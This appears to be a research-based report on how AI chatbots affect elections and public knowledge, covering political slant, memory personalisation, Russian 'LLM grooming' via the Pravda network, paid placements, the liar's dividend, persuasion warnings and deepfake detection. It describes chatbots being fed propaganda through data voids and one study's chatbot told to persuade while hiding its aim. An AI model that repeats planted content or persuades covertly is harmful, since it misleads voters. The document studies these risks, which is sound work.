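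AI summaries may also reduce traffic to publishers' websites. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google showed a summary and 15% when it didn't. In another analysis, the median share of searches that ended without a click was 80% with a summary and 60% without one. Aral and colleagues warn that these are only associations. Part of the gap may come from the kind of search rather than the summary. They found that AI answers appeared for 60% of questions but only 12% of searches for a particular website, and people looking for a particular website are very likely to click.

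### Political slant

An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the parties and issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Given neutral requests, GPT usually wrote balanced or ambivalent text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote text that only supported the party or position. All of them generally complied when asked to argue for or against something. The paper also cites a similar US study in which every model leaned towards the Democrats.

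This result and the finding that Google's AI answers cite fewer left-leaning sources can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. The first compares what models write about two parties, and the second compares the links in AI answers with those in ordinary search results. A company's model could lean left in its own prose while its search product links more to right-leaning sources.

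A company can also add a slant through the instructions it gives its chatbot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about baseball. The genocide claim is false, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had promoted similar claims. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and said the change had broken its internal policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and require a review before anyone altered them.

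The episode shows that such a change requires only editing a few lines of text, not retraining the model. Publishing system prompts helps outsiders look for slanted instructions if the published version is the one in use, but it doesn't reveal slant that comes from training.

A user's own history can also slant a chatbot's answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers of 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the four days before the midterms, ChatGPT answered the same political questions on each participant's own account, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not shown which answers had used memory.

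ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers had to ask twice with memory on and twice with it off. If two answers with memory off typically differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.6, memory accounts for only the extra 0.1. The researchers found an extra difference of about that size (0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale). On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the participant's own side.

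A few answers moved much further. One Michigan Democrat asked whom to vote for and gave protecting democracy as the main concern. The answer was rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on it was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made outright recommendations, however, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial difference in their sources or tone.

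The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. It may also miss some personalisation, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. A shift of this size towards each user's own party would do little to help either party nationally, since Democrats and Republicans would move in opposite directions. It could leave the two groups slightly further apart, though the audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not users' beliefs. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a separate project involving MIT researchers, who say it is too early for definite conclusions about systematic bias.

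### Russian propaganda and the Pravda network

Outsiders can influence a chatbot by publishing material that it trains on or finds in a search. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. A report in the AI Incident Database counts 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and cites the American Sunlight Project's figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the sites mostly republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and that the American Sunlight Project warned they seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

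*LLM grooming* means publishing material in bulk so that AI models absorb or retrieve it and repeat it. The main evidence that it works is a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) instead blame *data voids*, subjects with so little reliable material that poor sources dominate the answers. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (University of Technology Sydney, 2025).

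Results since then have varied just as much, probably in good part because of the choice of questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers (128 answers per model). Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier studies asked too few questions of too few models, and built an automated tool to test chatbots on a larger scale. They found much less propaganda than earlier studies had, and less still when the questions were about Ukraine in general rather than a particular Kremlin narrative. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's version also cast doubt on it.

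Two other tests had results in between. Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

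The sources that chatbots cite also vary by language. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The figure did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. An answer can cite a Russian outlet in order to contradict it, but the citation can still be a legal problem in the EU, which has blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets.

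These results suggest that most propaganda gets into answers through data voids. If the Pravda network had groomed the models, the models should repeat its claims on well-covered subjects too, and they mostly don't. The results also suggest that controlling which sites a chatbot retrieves would help more than filtering its training data.

A propagandist can create an information gap by inventing a scandal. No reliable outlet will have written about it, so the first pages a chatbot finds will be the propagandist's own. Lawfare describes a Russian operation, Storm-1516, that works in much this way, spreading a story through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues therefore go too far when their subtitle attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to "information gaps, not manipulation".

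### Candidates who try to change the answer

Some American candidates also exploited data voids in 2026, mostly by honest means. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic information about him. When asked whom to support in the primary, one chatbot recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. The New York Times reports that the chatbot favoured Lloyd after he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website.

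One comparison of this kind is weak evidence, since chatbots often answer the same question differently on different days. But the approach might plausibly work, because a candidate's own page may be one of the few sources on a state primary, whereas a chatbot can find thousands of articles about a Senate race.

Lloyd relied on CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something that checks how chatbots describe a candidate. Its advice was to improve his website and his Wikipedia and Ballotpedia entries, and to post on Reddit. Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind the tool, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". That is probably an exaggeration for prominent contests, since campaign websites supplied only 4.6% of the citations in Gardner's 63 close races.

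Text can reach chatbots more quickly through other sites. Caucus AI, a company that tracks what chatbots say about candidates, found that new text on Wikipedia could appear in a chatbot's answer within about 12 minutes. A false edit could therefore reach voters before another editor removed it.

The consulting firm Visigent proposed going much further in a pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, according to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. Visigent offered to create hundreds of policy pages and citations, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and keep altering the content until the chatbots' answers reflected his platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and nothing in the account shows that it accepted the offer.

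Improving a candidate's own website is ordinary persuasion, because anyone who follows the link can see whose page it is. Paid placements can be more misleading, since a chatbot may cite several of them as if they were independent sources.

Some partisan groups hide their role by running websites, which critics call "pink slime", that pose as independent local newspapers. These sites influenced chatbots' answers about key midterm races, according to SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). Local news is a useful disguise because chatbots rely heavily on local journalism. Local and regional outlets supplied 17% of the citations in Gardner's data, compared with 10.8% for national news.

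## Does AI damage a society's ability to know what is true?

AI can make it harder for people to know what is true and to get others to believe them, but so far there is little evidence that it has done so across a whole society. Experiments show that politicians gain support by dismissing true reports as false. This works mainly against written reports, not video, and a plain denial may work just as well. Two formal models from 2026 describe how AI could do wider damage, but their conclusions depend on untested assumptions, especially about whether people who use AI check less for themselves and stop using other sources.

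### Four kinds of epistemic harm

*Epistemic harm* is damage to the ability of a person or a society to form well-founded beliefs. The resident deciding how to vote on the congestion charge could suffer it in four main ways:

- **False belief.** A chatbot tells her that the charge will be £5, and she believes it.
- **Unwarranted doubt.** She hears a genuine recording of the mayor promising to raise the charge later, and dismisses it because she has read so much about deepfakes.
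- **Loss of judgement.** She relies on the chatbot for so long that she can no longer tell a good source from a bad one.
- **Unfair treatment as a source of knowledge.** She films lorries idling outside her son's school, and the council dismisses the video as AI-generated.

In the last case, she knows what she filmed but can't get anyone to act on it, and her neighbours lose a fact they needed. A persuasion experiment would miss this harm because her own beliefs stay accurate.

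Loss of judgement is hard to study because it would develop over months or years. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who had AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", but this finding doesn't show whether they would judge worse without the AI afterwards.

### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *epistemic injustice* in 2007 and described two kinds. In *testimonial injustice*, people give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice against the speaker's identity. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people can't make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts.

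*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates the first kind with Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling water, and officials dismissed them until academics found dangerous levels of lead. For the second kind, the paper describes transgender people in societies with little understanding of gender variance.

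Under Fricker's definition, the council commits a testimonial injustice against the resident only if it doubts her because of prejudice. If it would have dismissed anyone's video, it has still harmed her as a source of knowledge, but not because of prejudice.

Kay and colleagues identify four ways in which generative AI can contribute to these injustices.

| Form | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
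| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data | ChatGPT wrote that grieving parents of school-shooting victims were paid actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use AI, or talk of AI, to discredit others | Users of the forum 4chan shared a guide to making racist images with a Microsoft tool |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents experiences it has no grasp of | An image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors broad American smiles |
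| Hermeneutical access injustice | Some groups get worse information than others | GPT-3.5 gave a lower average death toll for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish than in Kurdish |

The evidence is uneven. In the first example, a 2023 test, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write false narratives, and it did so for 80 of 100 prompts. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that this misinformation was simulated, not found in real use. Newer chatbots handle familiar falsehoods much better, at least when people ask about them rather than request propaganda.

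The fourth form has better recent support, since de la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots answered questions about voting less well in Spanish than in English. Calling this hermeneutical injustice stretches Fricker's term, though, because the term refers to a lack of concepts, and a Spanish speaker who gets the wrong deadline lacks only the correct date.

Some of the damage would be hard to observe. Kay and colleagues describe *testimonial smothering*, in which people who expect disbelief stop speaking up. If the resident doesn't film the lorries next time, researchers will have no dismissed video to count.

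### The liar's dividend

A candidate for Congress in Missouri claimed that the video of police killing George Floyd was a deepfake. Kay and colleagues count this as manipulative testimonial injustice, because it used doubt about AI to discredit the Black Lives Matter movement. The claim was also an attempt to gain the *liar's dividend*, the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so teaching people to be suspicious could help liars.

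Some simple probability shows why. Suppose the resident thinks it equally likely that the mayor did or didn't take a bribe, and then sees a video of him taking one. If he did, there was a 10% chance that such a video would surface. If he didn't, there was a 0.1% chance that somebody would fake one. The probability that he took the bribe is then:

10 ÷ (10 + 0.1) ≈ 99%

If she comes to think that the chance of a fake is 5%, the probability falls to 10 ÷ (10 + 5) ≈ 67%. Her doubt helps a guilty mayor whether or not it is justified. It is justified if fakes have become that common, but not if they are still rare and she has just read a lot of alarming articles.

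Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested the tactic in five preregistered survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, said something insensitive or embarrassing. In three of the experiments everyone read the report, and in the other two some participants watched a video instead.

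In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement calling the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The researchers had written both versions and told participants so at the end.

The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

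| Report and date | "Hard to know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 SD | 0.21 SD |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 SD |

These are substantial gains for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either statement. Blaming opponents even won some support from members of the opposing party.

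It is less clear how much public worry about fakes helped the politicians. In the third experiment, calling a story misinformation worked better than apologising, but Schiff and colleagues conclude only that it was "at least as effective" as a simple denial. If a simple denial works as well, liars could have gained most of this benefit long before deepfakes existed. One mayor, Jim Fouts, was already dismissing genuine recordings of himself as "phony, engineered tapes" in 2017.

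The video results also count against the idea that deepfakes were driving the effect, since a claim of AI fakery should help most with video. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because politicians in the text reports only had to deny a story, while those in the videos had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim.

Video's protection may also be weakening. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the November 2022 experiment, where one of the statements did work against video. Growing awareness may not be the reason, because the November 2022 experiment also used a different survey company and took place just after an election. All five experiments predate today's realistic AI video, and repeating them now would be the most direct way to test whether the protection has weakened.

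Only the last experiment found that the statements changed what people believed, reducing the share who thought the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%. This may be because it used a clearer question than the earlier experiments. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the statements may have worked on some people by making them admire the politician for standing up to the media, rather than by changing their beliefs. They also found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

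The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains false claims that real evidence is fake in terms of politicians' incentives. Experiments suggest that a politician has good reason to make such a claim about a written report. A politician caught on video had much less reason to do so in 2022, but may have more now.

### Does awareness of fakes reduce trust in genuine evidence?

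A broader fear is that people who constantly hear about fakes will stop trusting anything. Schiff and colleagues expected claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because each participant saw one or two such claims and answered within minutes. Hearing such claims for years might still reduce trust, and a single survey can't detect that.

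Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments also offer some reassurance, because people accepted corrections from a second AI just after learning that the first had probably misled them. But those were text conversations, and people may react differently to warnings about photographs and video.

In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a 2026 background paper for an intergovernmental partnership, Şimşek argues that fake broadcasts and articles erode trust in the news organisations they imitate. Ordinary AI errors may do the same. In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts after the BBC complained that they had put false headlines under its name. Readers would plausibly blame the BBC for such errors, but the incident doesn't show that they did, or that they trusted it less afterwards.

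To measure unwarranted doubt, researchers need to show people genuine material as well as fakes. Suppose the resident believes nine out of ten genuine videos and six out of ten fake ones. After a warning about deepfakes, she believes seven out of ten genuine videos and four out of ten fakes. The warning would look like a success in a study that showed her only fakes, but she has become more suspicious of both kinds of video and no better at telling them apart.

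Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. If ten of the next 1,000 videos she sees are fake, the warning will keep her from believing two of them but lead her to reject 198 genuine ones.

### What happens when AI learns from the beliefs it has shaped?

The harm could grow if AI systems learn from a public that they have already misinformed. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. The model tracks distortion, meaning distance from the truth, from one round to the next, both in people's beliefs on average (*e*) and in what AI tells them (*q*).

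In each round, people get a share *μ* of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Errors that pass between people are multiplied by *α*, which is above 1 if, for example, platforms promote sensational mistakes. People catch or forget a share *δ* of all errors, and regulators filter out a share *κ* of the AI's. This gives:

new *e* = (1 − *δ*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *α* × *e* + *μ* × (1 − *κ*) × *q*]

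Developers then retrain the AI on a mixture of old data, with weight *γ*, and whatever people now believe:

new *q* = *γ* × *q* + (1 − *γ*) × *e*

Errors eventually die out if

(1 − *δ*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *α* + *μ* × (1 − *κ*)] < 1

and grow without limit if the left-hand side is greater than 1. The retraining weight *γ* doesn't appear in this condition. As long as the AI learns something from society, *γ* affects how fast errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens.

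Bos and Bosi conclude that this loop can make collective knowledge collapse without anyone intending it, and that regulators should filter AI output more strictly as people rely on it more.

Their equations support a weaker conclusion. The part in square brackets is a weighted average of *α* and 1 − *κ*, and 1 − *κ* can't be more than 1. The left-hand side can therefore exceed 1 only if (1 − *δ*) × *α* does, and in that case errors would grow even if nobody used AI. So in the basic model, AI can't destabilise a society that was stable without it. For such a society, the formula for the minimum amount of filtering always gives a negative number, so none is needed.

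The table shows the equations' results if people discard 20% of errors each round, retraining weights old data and current beliefs equally, and nobody filters the AI's output.

| How much people amplify errors | Without AI | With AI supplying half of all information |
|---|---|---|
| A little (*α* = 1.1) | Errors shrink by 12% a round | Errors shrink by 8% a round |
| A lot (*α* = 1.6) | Errors grow by 28% a round | Errors grow by 2% a round |

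In the first row, AI makes errors last longer. In the second, it nearly stops them from growing, because the model assumes that, unlike rumours, errors people get directly from a chatbot aren't amplified on the way.

The more alarming conclusion holds again if using AI makes people check less. Suppose *α* is 1.2 and people discard 20% of errors. Without AI, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so errors die out. If people then get half their information from AI and discard only 5% of errors, the left-hand side becomes 0.95 × (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5) = 1.045, and errors grow.

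Bos and Bosi allow for this in an extension where people choose how much to check. They assume that checking becomes less worthwhile as AI content becomes more common and less accurate. This assumption is plausible because people with AI advice tend to stop admitting ignorance, but the extension's results depend mostly on it.

Another assumption, that nothing adds new errors, makes the model too optimistic. Errors in the model fade to nothing when the system is stable, but real chatbots keep making mistakes and propagandists keep publishing. Bos and Bosi also solve a simpler version in which the AI's distortion never changes. With the numbers in the first row of the table, society's distortion then settles at about 71% of the AI's, which would be lasting damage but not a collapse.

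The model also can't describe a collapse in detail, because its equations are approximations that hold only when beliefs are close to the truth. And it assumes that developers train on whatever people believe, without selecting better sources.

Researchers could test the main assumptions separately. They could track known errors through public posts and successive versions of a chatbot to see whether the errors spread and return. They could also give some people a chatbot for several months and compare how often this group and a control group check claims. The second test matters more because, in the model, AI destabilises a stable society only if checking declines.

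### Could better AI make human reporting more polarised?

AI could also affect public knowledge by being accurate. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) models how news outlets and other publishers might respond when readers can get a good, balanced summary from AI.

In their model, some facts in a story matter to everyone, while other aspects appeal to particular tastes. For the congestion charge, everyone needs to know the price and the start date, while cyclists and shopkeepers each care about different consequences. An outlet has limited space to divide between the two kinds of information. Each reader chooses one source, either an outlet or a free AI summary that is equally useful to everyone. The AI's reliability is the chance that it gets the story right. If it gets the story wrong, the summary is worthless, and readers can't tell whether that has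 happened.

An outlet covers the shared facts partly to attract readers whose tastes it doesn't serve well. These readers get the least from the outlet, so they are the first to leave when AI becomes good enough. The outlet then has less reason to cover the shared facts and gives more space to its remaining readers' particular tastes.

The effect appears in three phases as AI improves. The table applies Liu and Zhu's formulas to a market with two outlets, whose readers care as much about the shared facts as about their own tastes.

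| AI reliability | What happens | Space for shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | AI has no effect | 71% |
| 15% to 42% | Outlets cut some prices, and no readers leave | 71% |
| 60% | Almost half of readers use AI instead | 56% |

Liu and Zhu call this polarisation, but the cyclists' outlet only gives less space to facts that the shopkeepers' outlet would also report. The outlets don't take more extreme positions or publish anything false. The effect in this example is no larger than that of ordinary competition, since four outlets with no AI would give 55% of their space to shared facts.

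The result depends heavily on the assumption that each reader uses only one source. Someone who gets the price from a chatbot and then reads the cyclists' outlet has both kinds of information, so the outlet's narrower coverage may not harm her. The model also assumes the number of outlets stays the same. If AI puts some out of business, the loss of their reporting could matter more than any change in what the others cover.

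When Liu and Zhu instead assume that the AI depends on the outlets' reporting, the effect gets stronger, because outlets can weaken the AI, their competitor, by publishing fewer of the facts it needs. They also find that readers' judgements become less alike once some readers switch to AI. This result assumes that errors in different readers' AI answers are independent. If a popular chatbot gave everyone the same wrong answer, people might agree more and still be mistaken.

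Some early evidence fits the first half of the argument. Liu and Zhu cite figures from Piano, a company that works with publishers, showing that search traffic to hundreds of sites fell by 36% in 2025 while their total audience fell by only 9%. The search visitors who remained each brought in 31% more revenue from new subscriptions. This suggests that casual readers left first, as the model predicts.

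The evidence that content has changed is weaker. In a 2026 survey, publishers said they were emphasising newsletters for members, podcasts and their own research. These may help keep loyal readers, but a podcast can contain as many facts that rival outlets also report as a front page can. A better test would compare subjects where AI summaries arrived early with subjects where they arrived late, and measure how much space articles on each gave to these shared facts.

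### Earlier distrust and cheaper checking

Distrust of the news was growing well before generative AI became popular. Chesney and Citron described it in 2019 and blamed it partly on Donald Trump's attacks on "fake news". In a survey from the same year, cited by Schiff and colleagues, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. If trust has fallen further since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI isn't necessarily the cause. Researchers would need to show that trust fell faster than before, or fell most among people who encountered the most AI content.

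AI can also help people find out what is true. Şimşek argues that it makes convincing falsehoods cheaper to produce and weakens the incentive to pay for reliable reporting. But AI also makes many kinds of checking cheaper. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and in the UK trial they informed people about political issues roughly as well as a web search. Liu and Zhu mention Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which turns opposing opinions into statements that both sides can accept.

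AI is much better at checking claims against published information than at checking claims about events nobody has reported. A chatbot can find the price of a city's congestion charge in seconds if the council has published it, but it can't go to a school gate to see whether lorries are idling there. Somebody has to witness a new event and report it, and the publishers who pay for much of this work are losing traffic to AI summaries. AI may therefore leave people better informed about well-documented subjects while making it harder to establish what happened this morning or in a small town with no local newspaper.

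## What makes people less susceptible to AI persuasion and fakes?

In experiments, people resist a chatbot much better if they know it may be trying to persuade them, but knowing only that it is an AI makes no detectable difference. Labelling content as AI-made works better against fake images. But people often can't recognise AI-made media unaided, and the technical marks meant to identify it are easily lost.

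A protection can help people notice AI, discount what it tells them, or believe fewer false claims. Only the last is clearly a benefit. If the resident learns that the Yes campaign runs her voter guide, she may stop believing its accurate traffic figures as well as its invented asthma study.

### Telling people that it is AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7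 to 2.0). Nearly 95% of the people shown the AI label believed it, so few could have missed it. But the label called the AI an expert, which could have offset any distrust.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label could have added little, because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

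### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the side to argue and an order to hide its aim. The shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it was told to hide it.

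A more general warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views on housing or another political issue. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%.

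That percentage may overstate the benefit. The warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings of political bias on 2,144 Americans who were about to discuss economics with ChatGPT. One warning mentioned that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Two others told participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and the stronger of these also described chief executive Sam Altman's links to that party.

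| What people read first | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote this message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| This chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| This chatbot is an AI, and these are its instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% lower |
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% lower |
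| The same, with Altman's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% lower |
| People can prompt chatbots to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% lower |

### Why a motive matters more than authorship

Knowing a speaker's motive changes how much weight their evidence deserves. Suppose the resident thinks the congestion charge is as likely to reduce asthma as not. A neutral guide would mention a favourable study 80% of the time if the charge works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Hearing about such a study from this guide should raise her confidence that the charge works to 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%.

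A guide told to argue for Yes will nearly always find something favourable to mention, perhaps 95% of the time if the charge works and 80% if it doesn't. The same study should therefore raise her confidence only to 95 ÷ (95 + 80) ≈ 54%. Learning that the guide is an AI doesn't change these numbers unless she thinks AI systems choose their evidence differently from people.

This may also explain why Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked and DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected notice didn't. The warning raised the possibility that somebody had told the chatbot to persuade, while the notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct. But the experiments used different topics and models, which could also explain the difference. Naming the side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, perhaps because the side becomes obvious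 once the chatbot starts arguing.

Party loyalty may also matter. Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study wrote more and argued more after the strongest bias warning, which looks more like defending their side than reweighing the evidence.

Longer lessons can help too, though it is less clear why. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that playing the part of a language model in training for 15 minutes made people less likely to be persuaded by AI. The exercise also raised their self-rated AI literacy, but neither that nor their trust in AI explained why they were harder to persuade.

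In all these experiments, people received the warning or lesson in the same study as the persuasion. In everyday life, they may ignore a notice they see every day or forget a lesson they had months ago. They may also fail to spot persuasion without help, because a company can tell its chatbot to raise a subject only where it fits naturally, as Velez and colleagues did with theirs.

### Labels on images

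AI labels seem to matter more for images than for arguments. This would be expected, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD, and a "manipulated" label by 0.27 SD.

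The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post. People share images because they are funny or striking, not just because they believe them, so a label can protect the person who reads it without slowing the image's spread much.

### How well people recognise AI-made media

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers that searched the literature up to October 2024, found that people could not reliably detect deepfakes in any medium. More recent results vary by medium and, in part, by how the researchers chose their examples.

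In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers gave almost identical ratings to news written by AI and by people. But practice with language models seems to help a great deal. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a test in which five people who regularly used these models for writing judged whether 300 articles were AI-written, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners mistook an AI voice clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners did so 59% of the time. Simulated scam calls were even harder to judge, and listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did worse than chance, partly because they often thought real people were AI.

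**Images.** People did much better in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), where 1,664 participants classified 85% of portraits correctly. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, so someone who always answered "AI" could have scored about 67%. The AI-made portraits came from models available in July 2025, and those from newer models may be harder to spot. Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade among people using phones.

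*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 Americans on silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them made by generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on scenes of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They recognised only 53% of the fakes from commercial generators, and 41% of those from Seedance 2.0.

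People also misjudge real footage. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), a small study, the 87 participants mistook real clips of natural scenery for AI-generated ones about half the time. All these tests asked people to look for fakes, which they may not think to do while scrolling through a feed.

Confidence is a poor guide to skill, at least in judging videos. Xue and colleagues' participants predicted their average score accurately, but thought they ranked about 13 percentile points higher than they did. People who were too certain of their judgements were more willing to share the videos. Those who rated their AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident, so a lesson that makes people feel expert might backfire. These are only correlations, though, and a lesson could instead teach people how often they are wrong.

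Detection software isn't yet a reliable substitute. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on the crisis videos. The detectors averaged between 44% and 57%, where 50% is guessing, though they had scored between 68% and 99% on earlier collections of videos. A second group of detectors, based on language models, caught 46% of the fakes at first and 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the videos online.

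### Provenance records and watermarks

Another approach is to attach information about a file's origin when someone creates it. A *provenance record* does this with a digital signature. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC, according to Codefinity. In outline, it works like this:

1. A camera or program computes a short code from the file's contents.
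2. It signs that code with a secret key, along with details such as the device, the time and any edits.
3. A viewer's software recomputes the code and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the file without recording it, the check fails.

If the resident's phone had signed her video of lorries outside the school, the council would have found it harder to dismiss it as AI-generated. Unlike most other protections, a provenance record can give people a reason to believe content as well as a reason to doubt it.

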